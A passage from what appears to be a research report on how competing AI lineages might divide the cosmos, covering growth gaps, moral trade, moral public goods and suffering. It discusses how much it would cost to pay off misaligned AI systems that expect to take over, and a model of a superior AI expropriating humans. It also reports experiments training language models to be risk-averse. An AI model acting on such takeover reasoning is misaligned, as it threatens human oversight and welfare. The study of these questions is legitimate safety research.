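A lineage under human control might also never try to settle space. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* suggests that people may assign friendly AI systems to companies, police forces or governments whose mandates don't include doing so. Those systems could behave well on Earth and still leave every other galaxy to their rivals.

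### A small difference in growth

Suppose a good lineage starts with one per cent of all resources and grows at 4 per cent a year, because it spends part of its income on the people alive at the time. Everyone else grows at 5 per cent. If growth is continuous, the lineage's share after *t* years is

*s*(*t*) = *s*₀e^(−*gt*) / (1 − *s*₀ + *s*₀e^(−*gt*))

where *s*₀ is its starting share and *g* is the gap between the growth rates. With *s*₀ = 0.01 and *g* = 0.01, its share after 500 years is about 0.007 per cent. The lineage is nearly 500 million times richer than when it started, but the others are 72 billion times richer.

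If value is linear, the share is also the value, so the lineage has lost over 99 per cent of what its original share would have been worth. If value levels off with *k* at one part in a billion, it has lost about 0.0015 per cent. The table shows the effect of other gaps over the same 500 years.

| Gap in annual growth | Final share | Value with *k* = 0.001 | Value with *k* = one billionth |
|---|---|---|---|
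| None | 1% | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.61% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 1 point | 0.007% | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 2 points | 0.00005% | 0.0005 | 1.00 |
| 3 points | 0.0000003% | 0.000003 | 0.76 |

A saturation point of a few per cent or a tenth of a per cent therefore offers little protection against a persistent gap. Even a saturation point near one billionth only delays the loss. With a one-point gap, the lineage's share falls to a billionth after about 1,600 years, and the lineage then achieves only half of the attainable value.

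But growth at 5 per cent can't continue for that long. Humanity now uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and at 5 per cent growth it would need the Sun's entire output in about 610 years. Beyond the solar system, the speed of light limits how quickly anyone can reach new resources.

AI systems may grow much faster than 5 per cent a year, but this wouldn't help a slower lineage, because its loss depends on the total amount of growth, not on how long that growth takes. If the lineage always grows four fifths as fast as its rivals, it will have fallen behind by a factor of about 450 by the time they have grown from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's full output, whether that takes six centuries or six years.

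The lineage's share depends mostly on whether its spending grows with its income. In the example, it gives up a fifth of its growth forever. If it instead held its spending at the first year's level, that spending would soon become trivial compared with its income, and its share would settle at about 0.8 per cent instead of falling to 0.007 per cent. A lineage could therefore look after Earth's present population generously without losing much of its share of the cosmos, provided its consumption doesn't grow as fast as its wealth.

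### Does competition remove what is valuable?

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) fears that competition could change what kinds of minds exist. In one of his scenarios, people copy their minds onto computers and then hand over more and more mental tasks to specialised modules that do them better. Those who prefer to think for themselves, like hobbyists who grow their own vegetables, lose out to the rest. The result is a rich and intricate society in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers are still conscious, but constant drudgery has replaced humour, love and play.

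Bostrom uses the word "eudaemonic" for agents that keep consciousness and these enjoyments. They could lose by dying out, or they could survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but control an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth. Bostrom calls even this survival a disaster, because rivals would use up space and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. That judgement makes sense if value keeps growing with resources. Someone who thinks one star is enough for nearly everything worth having would worry about extinction but not much about a shrinking fraction.

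Carl Shulman, who has written about the long-term future of AI, is more hopeful. He imagines two civilisations that start expanding from nearby places at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed if they wait to create happy lives until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies. Their probes would need to carry an extra instruction to do this, which might slow them by one part in a trillion. After ten billion light years, they would be about four days behind, a smaller difference than accidents along the way would make.

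This only works because the accelerating expansion of the universe limits the race to some billions of light years. In endless space, even if the Eudaimonians were only a trillionth slower, the Locusts would eventually surround them and take almost everything. The expansion also reduces the incentive to burn whole galaxies for a little extra speed, since fewer unclaimed galaxies remain as the race goes on.

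If Shulman is right, a small lineage with equally fast probes could keep roughly its starting share. But a lineage that spends ten years working out what is good before it launches arrives everywhere ten years late, a delay about a thousand times as long as the one from the extra instruction. On Ord's figures, a civilisation with no rivals loses about two billionths of the reachable volume by waiting ten years. But if the first to reach a galaxy keeps it, a small lineage that waits that long could lose nearly everything.

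Carlsmith is less sure than Shulman that good values can keep up with locust-like ones. Like agents with good values, a paperclip maker would rather not burn galaxies, because it wants to turn them into paperclips, so it has a reason to agree to a slower race. A true locust doesn't want the galaxies for anything and would burn one to reach the next slightly sooner, so nobody could reach such an agreement with it. Carlsmith leaves open whether the burning would give it a real advantage, which depends on the physics of space travel. Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would burn resources too, as long as the extra speed gained them more than they burned.

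Bostrom and Shulman disagree partly about whether a lineage can compete for billions of years and still want the same things. Both think that error-correcting codes could prevent almost all copying mistakes. But Bostrom expects minds to change in other ways as they learn, enhance themselves and combine with one another, and he thinks that preventing this completely might require a static society that nobody should want. Even a very slow loss of resources to agents with other values would ruin Shulman's plan. If a lineage lost one part in a billion of its resources this way each year and got none back, it would have less than 0.005 per cent left after ten billion years.

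### Do patient lineages gain ground?

Christiano has also argued that selection could favour people who care about the long term. *Are selection forces selecting for or against altruism* quotes him as saying, "What natural selection selects for is patience." People who care what happens in a thousand years will invest in it, while others spend what they have. Forethought adds that altruists have particular reasons to save, because later spending can help more people, and that they may also have particular reasons to have more children.

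Reversing the growth example shows how strong this effect might be. If the good lineage grows at 5 per cent and everyone else at 4 per cent, its share rises from 1 per cent to 60 per cent in 500 years.

But patience can serve any values, as Forethought points out. A patient person may want a longer life or be devoted to a mistaken ideology. Suppose a good lineage starts with 1 per cent, equally patient lineages with bad values have 9 per cent, and impatient ones have the remaining 90 per cent. As the impatient lineages fall behind, the good lineage's share rises towards a limit of 10 per cent. A paperclip maker is about as patient as an agent can be, so a good lineage can't expect to overtake it by saving. And if someone settles the most important questions soon after advanced AI arrives, savers won't have time to increase their share much.

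*Should we expect the future to be good* breaks Christiano's argument into three premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that each generation's values shape the next, so the people who care most about the future have the most influence over it. The paper doubts that people with our values would gain the most influence, or that they would make the future good if they did. It concludes that we are deeply uncertain whether the future will be good.

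A lineage might also mistake temporary popularity for lasting influence. In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines someone whose actions are making the colour purple more common. If purple doesn't help the rest of that person's way of life to reproduce, it will decline when that way of life does. Likewise, a good lineage might persuade many others to adopt its values, but those values aren't secure in the long run if they make their new holders grow more slowly.

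### Would a stronger AI take a weaker party's holdings?

A lineage could match its rivals' growth and still lose everything to theft. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks when an AI that is far stronger than humanity and indifferent to human welfare would steal from people instead of trading with them. In the basic model, the AI wants zinc that people own. It gains more by stealing the zinc than by buying it, unless people punish theft. They will do so only if they would lose less by punishing it than they would from the theft.

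Thompson then weakens humanity's position step by step. If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI has a reason to limit its theft, because driving them away would reduce its future income. If they can't leave either, a patient AI still takes only part of what they produce, like a ruler whose tax revenue depends on his subjects' prosperity. In the last case, the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, but people can refuse to produce more than they need to survive, so the AI has to pay in advance for anything more. The worst outcome in Thompson's model occurs only if all three conditions hold, so that people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

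This is only limited comfort to a weak lineage, because Thompson's milder results depend on goods that the weaker party has yet to produce. Stars and gas clouds already exist, and a stronger lineage that could use them at least as well as their owners would lose nothing by removing those owners.

Even a restrained ruler could greatly reduce the value a weaker lineage achieves. If the ruler takes a fifth of what the lineage would otherwise reinvest, the lineage grows at 4 per cent a year instead of 5. Under linear value, this leaves it with less than 1 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had after 500 years. Under early saturation, it would lose very little.

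Bostrom doubts that property rights would hold up if eudaemonic agents became much weaker than their rivals. The rivals might seize power outright, or gradually win laws in their own favour. But he doesn't expect a war between all the eudaemonic agents and all the others. Advanced minds might be able to prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, so a coalition that wanted more members could offer eudaemonic agents lasting security in return for their support. If that coalition won, the eudaemonic agents' holdings would be safe. A small lineage's survival might then depend as much on luck and bargaining skill as on its strength.

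### When do shares stop changing?

Shares could stabilise once lineages have claimed everything within reach, if defending a galaxy is much easier than conquering one. 80,000 Hours' *War in space* discusses an analysis of this question by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who imagines a war between two equally advanced civilisations, one in the Milky Way and one in the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light years away.

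A laser beam fired from Andromeda would arrive without warning, but its operators would have aimed it using positions that were five million years out of date by the time it arrived. They could hit stars, whose paths are predictable, but not habitats that kept changing course at random. Projectiles travelling at nine tenths of the speed of light could steer towards moving targets, but defenders who saw the launch would have over a quarter of a million years to respond, and would only need to nudge each projectile off course. Invading ships would have to carry fuel for braking, and their exhaust would point at the defenders as they slowed down.

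Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually lose more than it gained by conquest, so a civilisation could probably keep the galaxies it had settled. But an attacker might hate its neighbour enough to ignore the losses, or might strike before a young civilisation had prepared. Defending well also sacrifices some efficiency, because the defenders have to scatter their infrastructure instead of building it around stars.

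A lineage with one per cent of the cosmos would be in a weaker position than the defenders in Millidge's analysis. If the other 99 per cent joined forces, it could hold out only if attack took more than 99 times the resources of defence. Rivals who only wanted its resources would still have little to gain, since it would hold just one per cent of the total. Distance provides most of the protection in Millidge's analysis, and lineages that divided up a single galaxy star by star wouldn't have it. The nearest star to the Sun is about four light years away, so by the time an attack from there arrived, the attacker's information about the defender's positions could be only about eight years old. A small lineage would probably be safer with a few whole galaxies than with the same number of stars scattered among its rivals.

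The expansion of space will eventually carry groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them, and the owners of each group will then be safe from outside attack. Gravity holds the galaxies within a group together, so competition there could continue for as long as anyone has energy to use.

Lineages could also fix their shares much earlier by agreement. Bostrom argues that only a singleton could reliably stop selection from removing what is valuable, because if one region protected its eudaemonic agents and grew more slowly as a result, other regions would outgrow it. He defines a singleton as any world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. It could be a stable alliance, or an authority that does little more than enforce basic rules, so it needn't be a single AI or have uniform values. It could also tax some kinds of agent to support others.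 Several lineages could each keep a guaranteed share under such a singleton.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require some limits of this kind, at least on locust-like values, but finds the power needed to enforce them frightening, since it could also impose tyranny or permanent stagnation. An agreement would be easiest to enforce before the first probes leave. If a lineage seized a galaxy ten million light years away, nobody on Earth would find out for ten million years, so the means of enforcement would have to travel with the probes.

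## Can trade make a small share worth more?

A lineage with a secure share can swap galaxies with its neighbours, or offer them something in return for using theirs differently. Toby Ord called such exchanges "moral trade" in a 2015 paper, *Moral Trade*. Parties with different values each give something up, and both consider the resulting world better. Through such trades, a lineage with linear values and one per cent of the cosmos might secure far more than one per cent of the possible value. Whether it can depends mostly on what the owners of the other 99 per cent want.

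Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of a rich collector who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. The collector has only a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but can buy nearly all of the coins because most owners would rather have the money.

Trade can also replace a fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, imagines a race between deep ecologists, who want to keep wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering in them. Each side has an even chance of winning everything, so if winning is worth 100 to it, the race is worth 50. The welfarists could instead offer to remove 60 per cent of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. Each side might then get 60 for certain.

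The compromise works because both sides can meet their most important concerns first. An agent whose value rises with the square of its resources would refuse an equal division of the cosmos and gamble on winning all of it, but Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

Moral trade is also rare today, even where the gains look obvious. In 2008, Ord suggested that charities campaigning for and against gun control should divert equal amounts of their spending to a cause both support. Tomasik, who quotes the suggestion, had never heard of an organisation that arranged this. Each side may overestimate its own effectiveness, or donors may care more about showing which side they are on than about changing policy. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent advisers and unbreakable contracts to remove some of the obstacles, such as mistrust and the difficulty of finding a deal.

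### Buying the distant galaxies

Suppose a hundred lineages each hold one per cent of every region of space. One is good and has linear values. The others want only the thousand galaxies nearest to Earth. The good lineage offers them its ten nearby galaxies in exchange for everything they own further out. Each of the other 99 gains about a tenth of a nearby galaxy and loses nothing it wanted. The good lineage receives 19.8 billion galaxies, so its share rises from 0.01 to 0.99999995. Under linear value, the value of the future rises by the same amount.

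*Stratified Utopia* describes a future divided in this way. Everyday human values, such as raising children and enjoying parties, get Earth and its surroundings, while values whose satisfaction keeps growing with resources get the distant galaxies and the far future. Both sets of values could be about 99 per cent satisfied. Besides markets, negotiation and war could produce this outcome, because negotiators concede what matters least to them and armies fight hardest for the regions their side cares about. *Stratified Utopia* still gives something like this future only about a 5 per cent chance.

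One danger is that people with modest wants might tell their AI systems to make as much money as possible, and those systems would then compete for every galaxy. People who care about status may want more than their neighbours have, however much that is. An AI that wanted paperclips would also drive up the price of stars.

Early saturation alone doesn't give the majority a reason to sell. Suppose it owns 99 per cent of the cosmos and sees no difference between one galaxy and another. An extra galaxy is then worth very little to it, but more than nothing, and the minority has only galaxies to offer in return. To trade, the minority needs something that the majority values more than the minority does. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several possibilities, including particular locations, earlier access to resources and protection from risk.

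Protection from risk could be worth a great deal. Suppose a conflict would give a majority lineage a 99 per cent chance of winning the whole cosmos and a linear minority a 1 per cent chance. If the majority's values follow the levelling-off function with *k* = 0.001, the conflict is worth 0.99 to it. A guaranteed 9 per cent of the cosmos is worth just as much, so both sides would prefer any division that gives the majority between 9 and 99 per cent to fighting. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics, selects the division with the largest product of the two sides' gains. In this case, the majority gets about 30 per cent and the minority about 70 per cent, although the minority could expect only 1 per cent from fighting.

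The two sides have to make this deal before the conflict, because a majority that has already won has nothing left to insure against. Moorhouse and MacAskill make a related point about people who value some things linearly but quickly get enough of others. They might settle for modest terms while they are still poor. Once they are rich, only their linear wants are left unmet, and those take far more resources to satisfy.

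Distance is another reason to bargain early. Tomasik calculates that representatives from across the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, would need 110 million years to meet at its centre and send back their decisions. The parties could instead make a deal before the first probes leave, either dividing space into regions or agreeing on a single package of instructions for every probe to carry. With a single package, nobody could cheat by settling more than their fair share.

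### When other lineages want the distant galaxies too

The good lineage in the first example had no competition, but Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models a case where it would. A few holders of power have the right values, which are linear. Others are "rivals", whose values are also linear but not resource-compatible with the right ones, meaning that the same resources can't come close to fully satisfying both at once. Everyone else is an "easygoer", who might want a pleasant Milky Way and care little about the rest of the universe.

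The parties then auction off space. The easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, but the distant ones stay cheap, and the holders of the right values divide them with the rivals. If *B* people have the right values, *R* people are rivals and all are equally wealthy, the fraction of the possible value achieved is

*B* / (*B* + *R*)

The number of easygoers doesn't appear in the formula. One person with the right values and no rivals gets nearly everything, even among a million easygoers.

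Before anyone knows who has which values, the expected result depends on three numbers. Suppose there are *N* holders of power, each of whom independently has a probability *p* of having the right values and *q* of being a rival. The chance that nobody wants the distant galaxies is (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ, and the future is then worth roughly 0. If at least one person wants them, each person who does has a probability *p*/(*p* + *q*) of having the right values. The average fraction in good hands is therefore *p*/(*p* + *q*), however many people want them. Multiplying this by the chance that somebody does gives an expected value of

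(*p* / (*p* + *q*)) × (1 − (1 − *p* − *q*)ᴺ)

If there are 10,000 holders of power, and one person in 10,000 has the right values and another one in 10,000 is a rival, the chance that at least one holder wants the distant galaxies is 0.865. The expected value is half of that, or 0.43. If everyone instead kept an equal share and nobody traded, the expected value would be 0.0001.

The next table keeps *p* at one in 10,000 and varies the other two numbers.

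| Holders of power | Rivals are one in a million | Rivals are one in 10,000 | Rivals are one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

Adding power holders improves the average outcome only until at least one of them is likely to want the distant galaxies. Beyond that point, adding more makes the outcome more predictable but no better on average. Forethought guesses that rivals for these galaxies are about as common as people with the right values, since both have to care about remote places and times. If more than one person in ten is a rival, a few people with the right values can achieve very little. The model leaves out anyone who would destroy the galaxies rather than use them, and Forethought finds that including such people lowers the best number of power holders.

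These figures are for people, most of whom seem not to care about galaxies they will never see. Rivals could be far more common among AI lineages. In this model, any AI with linear values that are wrong is a rival, such as one that wants as many paperclips as possible. There may be only ten lineages, and their developers' training methods would influence how much they want.

With ten lineages, each with a one in ten chance of being good, the model gives these results:

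| Chance that a lineage is a rival | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 |

The first figure equals the expected value when any one share is enough for full value, and the last equals the expected value under linear value without trade. So if the other lineages are easily satisfied, dividing the cosmos among several lineages can be a good hedge even though the right values are linear, because the good lineage ends up with nearly all the resources through trade. But if the others all want as much as possible, trade adds nothing in this model.

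The model assumes that good lineages and rivals are equally wealthy. If a good lineage bids against a single rival with nine times its wealth, it gets only a tenth of the distant galaxies. A good lineage that fell behind during earlier growth would therefore be a weak bidder.

The good lineage may also be the one that is easily satisfied. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call values "resource-satiable" if a modest amount of resources can satisfy them. They argue that in a very rich future, powerful actors should spend at least a minute fraction of their resources on such values when the only objection is that doing so uses resources. In an extreme case, it may hardly matter whether a very rich state gives away 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent of its income, as long as it gives something. If the good lineage's values level off with *k* equal to one millionth,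 a gift of 0.1 per cent of the cosmos is worth 0.999 of the best feasible future. The good lineage hardly needs to bargain in that case if its neighbours are slightly generous.

### When every lineage wants as much as possible

If every lineage has linear values and doesn't care where its galaxies are, none of them will give up galaxies for little in return. They could still gain by using the same galaxies for more than one purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of what they call a hybrid good. One group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, and the two might agree to create beings that are both very blissful and very wise.

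Two equal parties can at most double their value in this way. Each achieves 0.5 by its own standards if it uses only its own half of the cosmos, and 1 if they fill the whole cosmos with something perfect by both standards. A hundred equal parties could in theory gain a hundredfold, but only from something nearly ideal by a hundred different standards at once. According to Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), such a thing probably would not exist in most cases.

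A small party can more than double its value by trading with a larger one. Suppose a majority with 99 per cent of the cosmos runs digital workers and doesn't care how they feel. Giving them happy lives would reduce its output by half a per cent. The good lineage offers its one per cent of the cosmos in return for this change. The majority's value then rises from 0.99 to 0.995 by its own standards. If the happy workers' lives are half as good as the best use of the same resources, the good lineage's value rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

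But if the best use of a galaxy is a thousand times better than filling it with happy workers, the deal is worth only 0.001 to the good lineage, a tenth of what it could achieve alone. Moorhouse and MacAskill, who expect large gaps of this kind, doubt that parties with linear values would often gain much from hybrid goods.

Parties with similar values may even have less to gain from trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but believe in different gods, and Claudia, who cares about the environment. Nobody can worship Annie's god and Bob's god in the same act, but Annie or Bob could worship in a way that protects Claudia's forests. A good lineage might get better terms from a lineage with alien interests than from one that also wants flourishing minds but disagrees about what flourishing is.

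If the right values are linear and hybrid goods are unlikely, the outcome depends mostly on how much people with those values own before any trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear values as among people in general. So if one person in a thousand is an altruist, about one in a hundred of the people competing for distant galaxies would be. They also warn that a majority could ban what a minority values most, and that extortion could make bargaining worse than no contact.

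### Goods that everyone values a little

Parties with linear values could gain much more if they also shared some values. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. The name comes from Paul Christiano, and Forethought traces the idea to the economist Milton Friedman.

Suppose a million people each own a distant galaxy, which they can fill either with simulations of themselves or with flourishing civilisations. Everyone values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of flourishing civilisations, and nobody cares about anyone else's simulations. If they act separately, they all choose simulations, and each gets 1 unit of value. If they all agree to create flourishing civilisations instead, each gets 1,000 units, because each values all million galaxies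 at a thousandth of a unit per galaxy.

More generally, suppose *N* equal parties each value the shared good *m* times as much as their private one. Acting alone is worth 1 to each party and acting together is worth *Nm*, so they gain from acting together only if *Nm* is more than 1. A million people can gain even if they care very little about the shared good. Ten AI lineages can gain only if each values the shared good more than a tenth as much as its private goal, and even then they can't gain more than tenfold. A million copies of one system count as a single party, because they already share the same private goal.

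If the parties do agree, the future could be very good even though no single lineage devotes itself to the right values. But the goals they share may not be worth much. Forethought's examples are leaving vast regions of space as nature reserves, which might have no value, and punishing wrongdoers excessively, which would be harmful. Smaller groups might also make separate deals. For example, someone who values their nation's benefit a hundred times as much as everyone's would rather cooperate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

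Even when everyone would gain from an agreement, each person has a reason to stay out of it. If the other 999,999 people create flourishing civilisations, someone who fills their own galaxy with simulations gets 1 unit from the simulations and almost 1,000 from everyone else's galaxies, which is slightly more than the 1,000 they would get by contributing. If everyone reasons this way, everyone goes back to getting 1 unit.

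One possible solution is an assurance contract, which binds the people who sign only if enough others sign too. A single refusal stops the contract from taking effect if everyone must sign, but if only 90 per cent must sign, each person can hope that enough others will. Forethought models a thousand people who value a dollar spent on the shared good at one per cent of a dollar spent on themselves. In equilibrium, each signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time. With a hundred million people who value the shared good at 0.001 per cent, it takes effect about once in 100,000 attempts, although each signer would get $900 of value for every dollar they paid if it did.

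Ten lineages might find a unanimous contract easier, because each would know that its refusal would end the deal. But a lineage that expected such an offer could change its values to stop caring about the shared good. The others would then leave it out of the contract and pay for the good without it. Every lineage has this incentive, so they might all abandon their common value. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can reliably solve this and prefers governments that can tax everyone, together with widely distributed power. For AI lineages, that would mean many lineages under a common authority rather than many independent powers.

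Evidential decision theory offers a more speculative solution that doesn't need a contract. Under this theory, an agent should treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose. If the universe contains vast numbers of agents that reason alike, each can expect many more of the others to contribute to the shared good if it contributes itself. Even a lone dictator would then have a reason to contribute. This depends on agents accepting a disputed theory and believing that their choices are correlated.

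### When cooperation doesn't increase shared spending

All this assumes that people spend more on the shared good when cooperation makes it cheaper. Some people may instead spend a fixed fraction of their resources on it, in which case neither cooperation nor the number of parties makes any difference. Forethought thinks this is close to how people behave now, since donors rarely give more when they learn that a charity achieves a lot per dollar. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give each year only about 6 per cent of the income their wealth could produce.

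With diminishing returns, dividing power can reduce spending on the shared good. Suppose everyone's value is the square root of what they spend on themselves plus the square root of total spending on the shared good. Forethought's equations then give these results for ten lineages:

| Who controls the resources | Fraction spent on the shared good |
|---|---|
| One lineage | 50% |
| Ten lineages acting separately | 9% |
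| Ten lineages acting together | 91% |

A single lineage soon satisfies its private wants and can spend the rest of its resources on the shared good. If ten lineages divide the cosmos, each has its own private wants to satisfy first and would rather leave the shared good to the others. So a divided cosmos could be much better or much worse than a united one, depending on whether the lineages can make binding agreements.

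A single lineage can sometimes do better than ten that cooperate perfectly. Suppose each lineage wants one unit for itself, gains nothing from a second, and values each unit of the shared good at a twentieth of that first private unit. If there are 20 units in total, a single lineage keeps one and spends 19 on the shared good. Ten lineages keep one each and spend only ten on it, because a unit of the shared good, even counting its value to all ten, is worth only half as much as a first private unit. This matters less when resources are abundant, since with 20 billion units the difference would still be only nine units.

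### How much do AI systems want?

Most of these results depend on whether AI lineages would be easily satisfied or would want as much as possible. Developers may be able to influence this. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing value, whatever else they want. Their target is a utility function with a ceiling,

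*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−*αw*)

where *w* is the AI's wealth and *α* determines how soon it has enough. If *α* is 0.01 per dollar, the AI prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

The aim is to make misaligned AI systems cheap to pay off. Suppose an AI believes it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources linearly, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. If it has the utility function above and believes there is a 51 per cent chance people will keep their promise to pay, about $394 is enough. Even with *α* ten thousand times smaller, $3.94 million is enough, so the training doesn't have to be precise. But no payment works if the AI is more confident of taking over than of being paid.

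In the auction model, successful training of this kind would turn rivals into easygoers. With ten lineages, cutting the chance that a lineage is a rival from 90 to 10 per cent raises the expected value from 0.10 to 0.45.

Researchers have so far tested such preferences mainly through hypothetical choices. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fitted utility functions to language models' answers about risky options. Standard functions best fitted models trained to follow instructions. Models without that training, and models further trained on human feedback, often made more complicated or inconsistent choices. These results don't show that language models in general want either modest or unlimited amounts. Prompts did little to change a model's attitude to risk, but further training reliably moved it towards a chosen utility function.

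Any such training will have to use small gambles, since nobody can offer an AI a real gamble over galaxies. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to be cautious when the stakes were low and then tested it with astronomical ones. The caution only partly carried over, and even the best versions chose the risky option about a third of the time at astronomical stakes.

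Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described a character instead of giving models examples of correct choices. They wrote short first-person statements, such as that money, computing power and other assets had steeply diminishing value for the speaker. They then trained four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they were always given those statements.

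In one test question, the model has $70,000 and must choose between two gambles. The first offers an 86 per cent chance of gaining $28,000, and the second a 78 per cent chance of gaining $890,000. If either gamble fails, the model loses the whole $70,000. The average gain is about $14,000 for the first gamble and $679,000 for the second, but an AI with the target utility function should choose the first because that gamble is less likely to lose everything.

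Google's two Gemma models learned to behave almost as cautiously as models that had the description in their prompts. The two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. But when the researchers changed the format, for example by placing the choice inside a larger task, the best versions of the Qwen models made the target choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 per cent for Qwen models trained on examples in the original format. Dhoot and colleagues found that a prompt alone made all four models cautious, but *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* did not find this, so the effect of prompts probably depends on the model and the wording.

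As a side effect, the training made all four models favor immediate rewards more strongly. It also made the largest Gemma model too cautious on every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution. The models' stated interest in gaining wealth hardly changed. This matters for trade because an AI could refuse risky gambles and still try to get every galaxy it safely could. These models are far weaker than the systems that might one day divide up the cosmos, and none of the tests gave them a real chance to seize anything.

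Developers could also satisfy any wants an AI already has that take few resources to meet. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that this would give the AI less reason to disempower its developers and more reason to reveal what it wants. Some people have suggested going further and giving AI systems a harmless wish that takes almost no resources to grant, such as keeping a tungsten cube on a particular desk.

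If the right values are linear, though, it would be a mistake to make every lineage easily satisfied, because nobody would want the distant galaxies enough to make good use of them. If the training failed for one lineage in a hundred, that lineage could buy them all for very little, whatever its values were. Thornley and MacAskill's proposal concerns only the resources that an AI controls for its own purposes, so an AI with modest wants could still settle galaxies for people who cared about them. Those people would need linear values and enough influence to direct an AI to settle the galaxies before somebody else bought them.

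## Can other lineages cancel what a good minority achieves?

So far, this report has assumed that the worst other lineages can do is waste their own galaxies or take someone else's. But a lineage could also fill its region with suffering, threaten to do so unless others meet its demands, or destroy everything within reach. Any of these could cancel what a small good lineage achieves, and if value saturates early, very little of such harm may be enough.

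### Suffering in other regions

A lineage could create suffering without being cruel, for example by running vast numbers of digital workers and not caring how they feel. Suppose a good lineage puts a fraction *g* of the cosmos to good use, while other lineages put a fraction *b* to uses that are as bad per galaxy as the good uses are good. If value is linear in resources, the total is *g* − *b*, so bad use of one per cent of the cosmos cancels a good lineage's one per cent share. MacAskill tentatively estimates that, given our uncertainty about which moral view is right, bads such as suffering should weigh about four to ten times as much as goods such as happiness. At those weights, bad use of 0.1 to 0.25 per cent of the cosmos is enough to cancel that share.

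If value has a ceiling, the answer also depends on when we apply it. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods:

- *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods and then applies the ceiling, which gives V(*g* − *b*).
- *Separate aggregation* applies one ceiling to the goods and another to the bads, and then subtracts. If the two ceilings are equal, this gives V(*g*) − V(*b*).

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a future with 10 units of good and 1 unit of bad to a future with 5 units of good and nothing bad. If *x* units are worth *x*/(*x* + 1), joint aggregation values the first future at 0.90 and the second at 0.83. Separate aggregation values the first at 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the second still at 0.83, which makes the second about twice as good. They find separate aggregation more natural.

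In the next table, a good lineage has one per cent of the cosmos and *k* = 0.001, so its share is worth 0.91 if nobody does harm. In the last column, bads have no ceiling, but the first small amount of bad still counts as heavily as the first small amount of good.

| Cosmos put to bad use | Linear value | Joint | Separate, equal ceilings | Separate, no ceiling on bads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
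| 0.01% | 0.0099 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.90 | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.83 | 0.08 | −4.1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −9.1 |

Under separate aggregation, the good lineage is already on the flat part of its curve, while the first bad galaxies are on the steep part of theirs. A tenth as much bad as good therefore removes more than half of the value, or all of it if bads have no ceiling. Giving the good lineage ten times as many galaxies would hardly help, because it would only raise the value of its goods from 0.91 to 0.99.

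The lower the ceiling, the less harm it takes to cancel what a good minority achieves. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a civilisation that has spread to all 10²² stars within reach and is good everywhere except in one star system. The same fraction of the world's $400 trillion of wealth would be about four millionths of a cent. If a utopia around one star is more than halfway to the ceiling on goods, and the view treats goods and bads symmetrically, then one bad star system is more than halfway to the ceiling on bads. The future as a whole then achieves less than half of the attainable value.

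A good lineage with one per cent of those stars is no safer, since its share is already worth almost 1. Under the levelling-off function with *k* = 10⁻²² and equal ceilings, a hundred bad star systems would reduce the total value to about 0.01. Without a ceiling on bads, one bad star system would cancel everything the lineage achieved, and a second would make the future worse than extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find it implausible that there is also a meaningful limit to how bad things can get. If a future full of suffering were already close to such a limit, then under separate aggregation it could be right to add any amount of further suffering to gain a little happiness. Under joint aggregation, it could be right to toss a coin between vastly more suffering and just enough happiness to make up for the existing suffering. It also seems that a larger version of any bad future could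 be twice as bad.

### When a single star decides the verdict

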